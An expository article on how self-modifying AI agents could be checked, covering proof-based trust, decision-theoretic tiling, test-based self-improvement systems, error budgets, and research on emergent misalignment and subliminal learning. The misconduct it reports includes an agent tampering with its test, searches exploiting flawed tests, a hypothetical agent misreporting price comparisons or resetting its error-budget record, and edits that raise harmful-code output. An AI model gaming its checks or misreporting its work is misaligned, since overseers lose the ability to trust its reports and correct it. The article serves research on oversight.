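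By this standard, the purchasing agent could learn to handle a currency it previously couldn't process, but it could not raise its limit from $50 to $500, because that edit would change what it does with the $120 chair. Amin's system also allows changes to the standard that governs each level, if they pass a check at the level above. Amin suggests that language models could write both the edits and the proofs, because only the small proof-checking kernel needs to be trustworthy. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and check are impossible in principle.

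### Probabilistic trust

The obstacle arises only if an agent accepts a statement completely or not at all. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that reasons this way can think its successor's conclusions are usually right without accepting all of them. A commenter on *seeking collaborators* says they lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

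This requires probabilities for mathematical statements, such as what a program will output. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has had time to find the proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method for assigning and revising such probabilities with limited computation. It treats them as market prices, set so that no gambler with an efficient strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. Soares gives the example of a digit far along in π. Until someone calculates it, a sensible reasoner should be as confident that it is a 5 as that it is a 3.

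Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learns only that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it will now give that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. This kind of trust is much closer to how people delegate than □φ → φ is, but the guarantee holds only in the long run. The known algorithm is too slow for practical use, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The purchasing agent could spend the company's money long before the guarantee became useful.

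A theory of belief also does not determine which edits an agent will make. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) connects probabilistic belief to decisions. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

Many familiar decision rules fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Paying after heads only loses money, so most decision rules advise against it. But a commitment to pay, made before the toss, is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an agent that expects to refuse has a reason to edit itself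 beforehand. Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this reason by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, so it can fail when its choices have to fit together. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button twice, without remembering its first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it believes it will press red the other time, it should press red now. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem by choosing all its responses together. Demski and colleagues easily prove that UDT 1.1 tiles if rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled every response in advance never has to trust a later decision.

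Their main theorem therefore concerns UDT 1.0. It shows that, under five assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action to its best ordinary action.

| Assumption | What it means for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | An edit fixes what the agent will do in exactly one other situation, and what it fixes cannot be another edit |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response through an edit is worth the same as giving that response without the edit |
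| Action Coordination | The response that looks best alone is also best when the agent takes its other choice into account |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whatever my later calculation selects as best" at least as highly as the option that really is best |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose |

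Suppose the agent can make an edit in the morning so that, if a supplier offers the $120 chair that afternoon, it must ask the owner. It values asking at 9 and buying at 6. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the edit is worth 9, the same as asking without the edit. By Faith in Joint Argmax, leaving the choice to the afternoon is also worth at least 9. The remaining assumptions ensure that the agent's ordinary procedure will make that choice, so the edit offers no advantage.

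Now suppose the agent thinks it has a 10% chance of miscalculating in the afternoon and buying the chair. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so the agent prefers the edit. Demski and colleagues compare their assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They acknowledge that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle, and they describe their proofs as sketches.

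The theorem is also too narrow to settle the question of the faster proof search. It covers edits that force particular actions, and Fine-Grained Fairness assigns no extra value to an edit that lets the agent make the same decisions sooner. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to abandon its way of deciding, but it does not show how an agent could approve a successor that thinks better. An agent might also make an edit to which it is indifferent.

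*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace the strongest assumption with one that an agent can come closer to meeting as it learns. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, then its preference for an edit is also at most ε, other things being equal. In the chair example, ε is 0.3. The paper also argues that, under further conditions, the average error falls to zero as the agent learns from rewards.

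An average can approach zero while errors continue. If the agent made a serious mistake on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. The rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the mistakes would never stop, and a single bad edit might be irreversible. The manuscript also assumes, for its main result, that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. It offers two ways to drop this assumption: accept that the agent may not find the best policy, or require it to keep exploring. For the purchasing agent, exploring would include trying purchases it expects to go badly.

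### Does the obstacle matter for systems that do not act on proofs?

A language-model agent that rewrites its instruction file does not prove that the new text is safe, so Löb's theorem neither prevents the edit nor provides any assurance about it. People already disagreed about whether the theorem still reveals a problem for such systems before the systems existed.

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano argues that a capable agent needs no special form of self-trust. If an agent shares our values and estimates things as well as we do, it can estimate the value of creating a successor like anything else, without predictably setting it too high or too low. He points out that people have no axiom guaranteeing their own reliability either. They trust themselves as far as experience supports it, and change their minds when they learn something new. If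 such an agent learned that it gave a statement a probability of 49% and also that the statement was true, it would start to believe the statement.

Several of the anonymous reviewers held similar views. One expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but do not base every decision on a proof. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle. But he did not think heuristics would be enough. If a heuristic approximates a method that fails, it will probably not work well either, and self-referential arguments like Löb's are not confined to logic. For example, the program that runs a checker and then does the opposite of the checker's verdict causes trouble for any checker, whether or not it uses proofs.

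The disagreement is partly about how many edits have to go right. If an AI system makes a billion changes to itself, even a tiny chance of error at each one could be disastrous, and formal proof might seem the only way to be confident enough. Christiano replies that there may be only tens of important changes before the system's abilities make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each would multiply the system's efficiency by more than 13. If he is right, a chain of 100 weaker theories would be long enough, although its users would still need proofs at every step.

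If the original agent wrongly rejects a valid kind of argument, it might design successors that reject it too. Christiano doubts that this error would last, because an agent that wants accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever reasoning produces them. This tendency helps most with reasoning whose results the agent can check, and less with an edit whose effects appear only after the agent can no longer reverse it.

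Soares traced most of the difference in research priorities to two other questions: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first. Neither has a mathematical answer. But the probabilistic results make Christiano's starting assumption more specific. He assumes an agent that can accurately estimate the value of its successor's decisions. Faith in Joint Argmax requires something close to this, and the later manuscript tries to obtain it through learning.

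In the Arbital essay, Christiano expects ordinary evidence to provide much of the confidence that proof would. Earlier versions of a system could watch their successors work and confirm that a change does what its designers intended. He worries most about errors that subtly change what a program aims for while leaving its behavior almost exactly as before, but he thinks such errors are much easier to avoid than bugs in general. For the purchasing agent, the old version could review each order that the new one places, though this would slow down the faster search.

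## Testing an edit on a sample of tasks

Without a proof, the company can run an edited copy of its purchasing agent on a sample of orders and keep the edit if the copy scores better than the current agent. Most working systems that modify themselves use some version of this test. It needs no axioms about suppliers, and it covers the language model as well as the code around it. But the result holds only for orders like those in the sample, and part of any difference in score is luck. If the current agent handles 80% of orders correctly, a copy whose edit has no effect may well score 76% or 84% on the next 50 orders.

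### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proof with tests on programming tasks. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks an agent from an archive. This parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and if it can, it attempts another 50. In the main experiment, only agents that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to another 140.

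A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no better than its parent. Its score affects only how often the software later picks it as a parent. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to be picked, but any agent can be. This lets the search pass through bad versions. Two of the edits that led to the best agent, in rounds 4 and 56, produced agents that scored below their parents.

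On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits included a tool that replaces a piece of text instead of a whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent make all the edits, progress soon levelled off. When they dropped the archive and always edited the latest version, a single bad edit made later improvement harder.

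Most of the gain does not seem to come from overfitting to the test tasks. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, which it had never seen. However, a high score can have worse causes than overfitting, and in a side experiment one agent tampered with the test.

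Scores from so few tasks are also noisy. On 60 randomly chosen tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 40% will usually score between 28% and 52%. A search that picks the agent with the highest of many such scores tends to pick one whose score is too high by chance. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent solved about 14% of both.

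### Scores and descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, since editing itself is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing the measure each system uses to choose parents, the agents it will edit, with how well those parents' descendants performed. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving coding agent, the correlations on the two benchmarks were between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform.

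Their alternative is to score a whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure is the share of tests passed by all agents in the clade together. Suppose two versions of a coding agent have each produced three children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| Agent | Passed by the agent | Passed by its children | Passed by the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8, 7 and 9 | 36 of 80 (45%) |
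| B | 9 | 12, 13 and 14 | 48 of 80 (60%) |

Although A scores higher, B is the better parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose it for the next edit. For each clade (an agent and its descendants), it randomly draws a plausible success rate based on the results so far, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results can therefore still be picked. After every task, it also chooses between testing an existing agent further and creating a new one, so it doesn't have to run an agent that is doing badly through a fixed list of tasks.

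The clade measure correlated with the descendants' later success at 0.63 and 0.78. On SWE-bench Verified, the system's best agent scored 56.7%, against 50% and 53.3% for the two older systems, and the search used less than half the computing time. These percentages are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, on which the lead over the next system would be only two tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

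The clade measure doesn't help a checker assess a new edit, because the edit has no descendants yet and its clade score is just its own score. To learn more, the company would have to let the edited agent make further edits, which is easy for copies in a test environment but risky for an agent with a payment account.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true value of each clade could do what a Gödel machine does. They assume that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each edit uses one unit of it. Schmidhuber's design needs none of these assumptions. The first assumption does not fit the purchasing agent, because its mistakes count while it is still improving.

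Work in 2026 has mostly refined the search. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can also edit the procedure that proposes edits, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find which of their features help. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two more systems, one that combines edits from different branches of the search and one with a reviewer agent that evolves along with the coding agent.

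All this work concerns the harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that such methods, because they select edits by measured success, may accept edits that fit only the test tasks or make the agent lose abilities it had. The tests can also be wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, report that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong solutions, and a system that selects by test results will tend to exploit such flaws. They used a similar loop to improve their own software, which writes tests for agents. The loop kept the 4 of 32 proposed edits that brought the software's verdicts closer to the official ones on a set of validation tasks.

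### Why repeated testing misleads

Suppose the company uses a test that accepts a useless edit only 5% of the time. For a single edit, that may be good enough. But if the agent proposes 100 useless edits, about five will pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The simpler rule of keeping any edit that scores higher is much worse, because a useless edit will score higher by luck almost half the time unless ties are common.

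*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small language models that solve school mathematics and science problems. A second model proposed edits to their prompts. The mathematics runs used 40 problems to decide whether to keep an edit and 120 others to check whether it had helped. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these edits did not raise accuracy on the other problems, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

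ZayxShawn proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The checker starts with $1 and runs both versions of the agent on the same problems. Whenever exactly one version is right, the checker bets half its money on the edited version, gaining that amount if the edited version was right and losing it otherwise. It accepts the edit if it reaches $20, which takes eight wins with no losses, or ten wins with one loss. If the edit doesn't help, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

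A test of this kind is called anytime-valid, because the 5% limit on passing useless edits holds even if the checker looks at the result after every problem and stops at any point. With an ordinary test, the checker has to fix the number of problems in advance. If it instead keeps adding problems until the edit passes, useless edits will pass far more often than 5% of the time.

In runs that contained one large real improvement, the betting test accepted only that edit. A conventional test with a fixed number of problems did equally well. The betting test used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. Its 5% limit on the chance of a false acceptance applies to each edit separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance among 100 edits can be higher. The proof also requires that each new result have at most a 50% chance of favoring a useless edit. Reusing the same 40 problems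 could violate this requirement, since each edit builds on earlier ones that did well on those problems. ZayxShawn treats this as a question for experiments.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a system will ever accept a useless edit, however many it proposes. They call the current version the incumbent and the edited version the candidate. The utility U of a version is its average score, between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of tasks. The true gain of an edit is

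μ = U(candidate) − U(incumbent)

A false acceptance is the adoption of a candidate whose true gain is zero or less. The limit on such acceptances over the whole run is the error budget, δ, for example 0.05. Each attempt to confirm an edit spends part of it:

1. The system proposes edits and may try them out on development tasks as often as it likes.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring method and the rule for drawing tasks.
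3. Before anyone sees a result, the checker reserves a share αₖ of the budget for this attempt, where k is the number of the attempt.
4. The checker draws fresh tasks, runs both versions on each, and records the difference in score. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the share αₖ.
5. It counts the share as spent even if the candidate fails or the test crashes. The system then continues from whichever version is installed.

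Freezing the candidate prevents the system from adjusting it to the tasks used to test it. Running both versions on the same tasks prevents either from winning because it got easier ones. The tasks may come from a fixed pool that earlier attempts also used, as long as the checker makes new random draws after freezing the candidate. The result then applies only to tasks in that pool.

The evaluator, the test data and the record of budget use form a protected layer that candidates cannot change. Without this protection, an agent could reset the record after every failure and give each edit a full budget.

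The main theorem has a short proof. Let Fₖ be the event that attempt k ends in a false acceptance. Whatever happened earlier, the test accepts a useless candidate with a probability of at most αₖ, so the probability of Fₖ is also at most αₖ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

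The attempts don't have to be independent, so the tenth candidate may depend on everything the system learned from the first nine. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every edit the system adopts increases U, as long as U stays the same and nothing else changes the system.

For a run of unknown length, the shares must add up to no more than δ over infinitely many attempts. One schedule that works is

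αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). When the shares are added, all the terms in between cancel, and the total approaches δ. With a budget of 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045.

### The price of a small error share

A smaller share requires more evidence. Since the difference in score on one task lies between −1 and 1, a checker can accept the candidate if the average difference over n pairs exceeds √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). A pair is one task that both versions attempt. To accept a candidate with a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β, it is enough to have

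n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For the tenth attempt, αₖ is 0.05/110, and ln(1/αₖ) is about 7.70. If the company wants a 90% chance of accepting a good edit, β is 0.1 and ln(1/β) is about 2.30. The square roots are 2.77 and 1.52, and the square of their sum is about 18.4. For a true gain of 0.02, or two extra successes per 100 orders, the company needs 2 × 18.4/0.0004, or about 92,000 pairs. For a gain of 0.1, it needs about 3,700.

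| Attempt | Error share | Pairs for a gain of 0.02 | Pairs for a gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 | 5,000 |

The share shrinks about 5,000-fold between the first and the hundredth attempt, but the number of pairs needed only doubles. The size of the gain matters much more, since an edit with a fifth of the gain needs 25 times as many pairs. If a simulated order takes one minute, running both versions on 92,000 orders one after another would take about four months.

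The formula is cautious because it allows for differences that vary as much as possible. An edit often leaves most results unchanged. Suppose the candidate alone succeeds on 3.5% of orders, the incumbent alone succeeds on 1.5%, and they get the same result on the rest. The gain is again 0.02, but a test that counts only the orders on which they differ would need about 3,000 pairs at the tenth attempt. The owner could not know these percentages in advance, though a small trial might suggest them.

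Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each attempt has a fixed maximum strength, a system under such a budget will almost certainly accept only finitely many edits, because the required evidence eventually exceeds what any single attempt can supply. The company could give the agent a new budget, but the original guarantee would no longer hold for the agent's lifetime.

### Experiments with error budgets

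Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a problem small enough to calculate the true effect of every edit. A program had to compute 36 integrals numerically, and an edit changed how finely it divided each one. Its utility was the share of integrals it computed within a permitted error. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. Every rule that could accept an edit first screened it on eight tasks. With a permitted error of 0.001, the results were:

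| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Then require a test with a 5% limit per edit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Then require a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every edit | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

With screening alone, about three quarters of the runs accepted at least one harmful edit. The final programs were still almost as good as those produced under the stricter rules, because later edits often repaired the damage. The error budget prevented false acceptances but used nearly nine times the resources of screening. The ordinary 5% test also prevented them and used slightly fewer resources than the error budget. With a permitted error of 0.0001, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same success rate as the stricter rules.

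In a second set of simulations, with artificial edits and noisier results, the budget lowered the share of runs with a false acceptance to 0.15–0.20%, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the 5% test. But nearly all the extra edits that the 5% test falsely accepted had no effect, and the budgeted system also missed some useful edits, so it finished with lower utility in all four settings. At the tenth attempt, it had a 4.6% chance of accepting an edit with a true gain of 0.1, because it could use at most 512 observations. With that many observations, no test at the same significance level could have had more than a 14.6% chance.

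Wu and colleagues applied the method to a neural network's weights using ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They trained an image classifier, then continued its training at three different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. They selected the most promising version and compared it with the original on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. Only the new version was right on 3,941 draws, and only the original was right on 954. This was a gain of 11.9 percentage points in accuracy, so the system installed the new version.

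In the second round, the selected candidate scored 0.4 points higher than its parent on the development images. On the 25,000 draws, the candidate alone was right 401 times and the parent alone 405 times, and the system kept the parent. On a final set of images, the two differed by 0.04 points. Each comparison took about half a minute, whereas the training took about four hours. The comparisons were quick because classifying an image takes almost no time, but a coding agent's attempt to fix a program takes much longer. The learning rates came from short fixed lists, and there were only two attempts, so the run shows that the procedure works but not how often it makes mistakes.

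The first test justified approving that particular set of weights, but not the method of training at a lower rate. To approve the method, the company would have to repeat the training many times with different random choices. The same distinction applies if the purchasing agent proposes a new routine for rewriting its instruction file, because one good file is only a single sample of the routine's output.

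### Certificates for a whole agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the Statistical Gödel Machine's test into a larger system called SEA. SEA may change its harness and a small component that chooses between strategy instructions, but not the language model. In each round, it issues a certificate, which records whether it accepted a change and how much of the error budget it used. The tests are anytime-valid because SEA looks at its own results every round and so cannot keep to a sample size chosen in advance.

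With two of the stronger language models, the full system solved 28 and 34 of 52 programming tasks, compared with 24 and 29 when its additional mechanisms did nothing. These results come from single runs and provide little evidence about the test for harness edits, which Sengupta left out of the live runs because it took too long. The gains may come from other parts of the system, such as searching for a solution with tests that the model writes.

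An average gain can also hide losses on tasks the agent used to handle well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this in a framework also known as Safe Harness. It measures the gain on tasks where the current agent fails separately from the change on tasks where it succeeds. An edit passes if

λ > (1 − Z) × d

Here Z is the current failure rate, λ is the least that the edit adds to the overall score by fixing failures, and d is the most that results may change, on average, on tasks the agent already handles. Suppose the purchasing agent fails on 20% of orders and an edit fixes half of them, which adds 0.10 to the overall score. If results on the other orders change by at most 0.05 on average, they lower the overall score by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the net gain is at least 0.06. The company can only estimate these quantities,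 so the rule also subtracts a margin for measurement error. As with the Statistical Gödel Machine, the chance of any false acceptance over a planned series of edits stays below a chosen limit.

This rule stops working for very good agents. If the agent scores 0.95 and fails on 5% of orders, no edit can add more than 0.05. The rule deducts 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for possible losses, even if the edit causes none, which leaves only 0.0025 for measurement error. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that deducts the losses they measure for each edit. It can approve improvements that the first rule cannot. But the closer an agent is to a perfect score, the more tests any rule may need to tell a small gain from a small loss.

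Their experiment shows that a cautious checker can miss many good edits. Three procedures produced 288 proposed edits to a programming agent. On separate tasks, about a third of the edits appeared to meet a target of at least 0.05 for the gain on failed tasks and at most 0.50 for the change on tasks the agent already handled. The original check, based on 48 tasks at a time, approved two edits. Further runs on the separate tasks confirmed that one of the rejected edits was an improvement of at least 0.056. In the original check, its estimated gain on failed tasks was 0.146, but with so few tasks the lower confidence bound was only 0.038, below the required 0.05. The target is also loose, because by the inequality above it would guarantee an overall improvement only for an agent that failed on more than 90% of tasks.

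### An adopted edit changes the next test

Each test compares two fixed versions of an agent on a given distribution of tasks. Once the company installs the new version, that version proposes the next edits and may also change which tasks the agent encounters.

Error budgets still work well when an edit changes what the system proposes next, because the theorem allows each candidate to depend on everything that came before. But they ensure only that the adopted edits are improvements, not that the system will find more of them. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first edit leaves the agent unable to produce any further edit that would pass. The Gödel machine's target theorem would account for this loss because it compares the whole future with and without the edit, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine compares only current scores. An agent's score is only weakly linked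 to how well its descendants perform, which suggests that the loss could be large in practice.

An edit's effect on which tasks the agent receives is harder to handle. Suppose raising the purchasing agent's limit to $500 improves its average score by 0.02 on orders between $50 and $100, because the agent no longer waits for the owner. On larger orders, the score falls by 0.05 because the agent makes more bad purchases. In the test, 90% of the affected orders are in the lower range, so the average gain is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.013. After the edit, suppliers notice that the agent buys without asking and offer it larger bundles. If 40% of the affected orders are now in the upper range, the average change is 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.008, so the edit lowers the score even though the test was correct about the orders it sampled.

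Sengupta describes this as a loop in which the agent produces the data, evaluator, components and range of options that the usual guarantees take as given. The guarantees may still hold, but the existing proofs don't cover this case. Research on predictions that influence what they predict offers some hope, since under certain conditions repeated retraining converges if each change shifts the data only slightly. It remains a conjecture that the same is true of SEA's guarantees.

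Drawing new samples after every edit helps with changes that have already happened. Safe Harness already requires this, because a new version fails on different tasks from the old one. But the company needs to know how an edit will change future orders before installing it. Cai and colleagues give a correction that subtracts the largest possible effect of such a change from the guaranteed gain. To use it, the owner would have to set an upper bound on how much her suppliers will change their offers, and she would have to do so before any of them has dealt with the edited agent.

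## Edits that look harmless and pass their tests

An error budget limits how often a system adopts edits that lower its score. But two edits with the same score can differ in ways the score doesn't measure, so the purchasing agent's owner has reason to read an edit as well as test it.

### Reading the edit

If an edit is a line of text, the owner can see exactly what changed, but the edit's effect depends on the model that interprets it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a harmful change that looked harmless. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve a coding agent over 20 rounds. At first, the agent's model wrote one answer to each problem. In the workflow that scored best, the model wrote three answers independently and a further step selected from them.

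With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of risky coding requests, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful code for 83.1% of them, up from 54.4%. This happened even though the workflow does not mention safety and asking for several attempts is a common way to improve code. The selection step tended to choose more detailed answers. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages to simulate this.

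The effect of a text also depends on how the agent uses it later. Suppose the purchasing agent stores a true note that the owner approved a $120 chair within seconds. It later summarises several such notes as "the owner approves chairs", then turns that summary into a rule to buy chairs without asking. Each change is small, and the original note was harmless. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, argue that legitimate information often becomes unsafe when an agent gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original situation justified. A reviewer therefore has to check how the agent may now use a sentence as well as how it is worded.

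The owner cannot read a change to the weights, and reading the training data instead would not reliably show her what the training will do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data.

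Most studies measure the effect with a small set of harmless open questions, often the same eight. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on the first and above 50 on the second. Domingues and colleagues tested how much this single rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

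Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A Δ of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, if a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The same training data can therefore damage one model badly and leave another almost unchanged. Some of this variation may have other causes, because Ministral also became less capable, which can lower its ratings, and the fine-tuning method may have reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

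The usual eight questions missed much of the damage. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on flawed mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. A checker that relied on these questions would have treated the two models in each pair alike.

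An edit can also seem to repair a model when it hasn't. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but they consider the evidence for it less robust than earlier work claimed.

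Some misalignment may be predictable before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by their link to misaligned answers. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. A checker might eventually use such signals to decide which behaviours to test or which parts of a network to inspect.

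A system that writes its own training data could spread flaws from one kind of work to the rest. The purchasing agent's records might include orders where it skipped a price comparison but reported making one. Retraining on those records could also make it less honest about budgets or deliveries, and a test that only scored purchases would miss this. But Betley and colleagues deliberately collected flawed examples, so their result doesn't show how often an agent's ordinary records contain enough flaws to have this effect.

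### Innocuous data that carries a trait

A careful reader could at least find the security flaws in Betley's training data. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, there seems to be nothing to find. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

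1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tuned a student on these examples. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and compared it with a control student whose numbers came from a model with no such instruction.

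The students often adopted their teacher's preference, and the effect was stronger with politicians. A student whose teacher was told to love Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. For pandas, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control numbers. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was 0.53, while guessing would give 0.50. Cloud and colleagues had also transmitted misalignment, and had used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

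The effect varies by model and trait. When the trait was a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers, one model's students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the weights. The effect grew and then shrank as they made this addition larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They could not tell whether the same holds for OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish how it fine-tunes them.

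Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually appeared only if the student had the same system prompt in training and testing. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time with its training prompt but 12.9% with no prompt, close to the 8.9% baseline. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits dependably. But because of this fragility, a checker that tests with a different prompt could miss a trait that returns in normal use. An agent that trains on its own sessions would probably have the same prompt in its training records and its later work.

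Such an agent also starts from the same model that produced its data, as the students did. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that the trait in these experiments came from outside. The researchers also trained each student only once. The purchasing agent could get a trait from its own instruction file. Suppose the file tells it for a month to value speed over price, and the company then retrains it on that month's order confirmations. The agent might still prefer fast suppliers after the owner restores the old file, although no confirmation mentions the preference. This example extrapolates from experiments on number sequences, but reading the confirmations would not rule it out.

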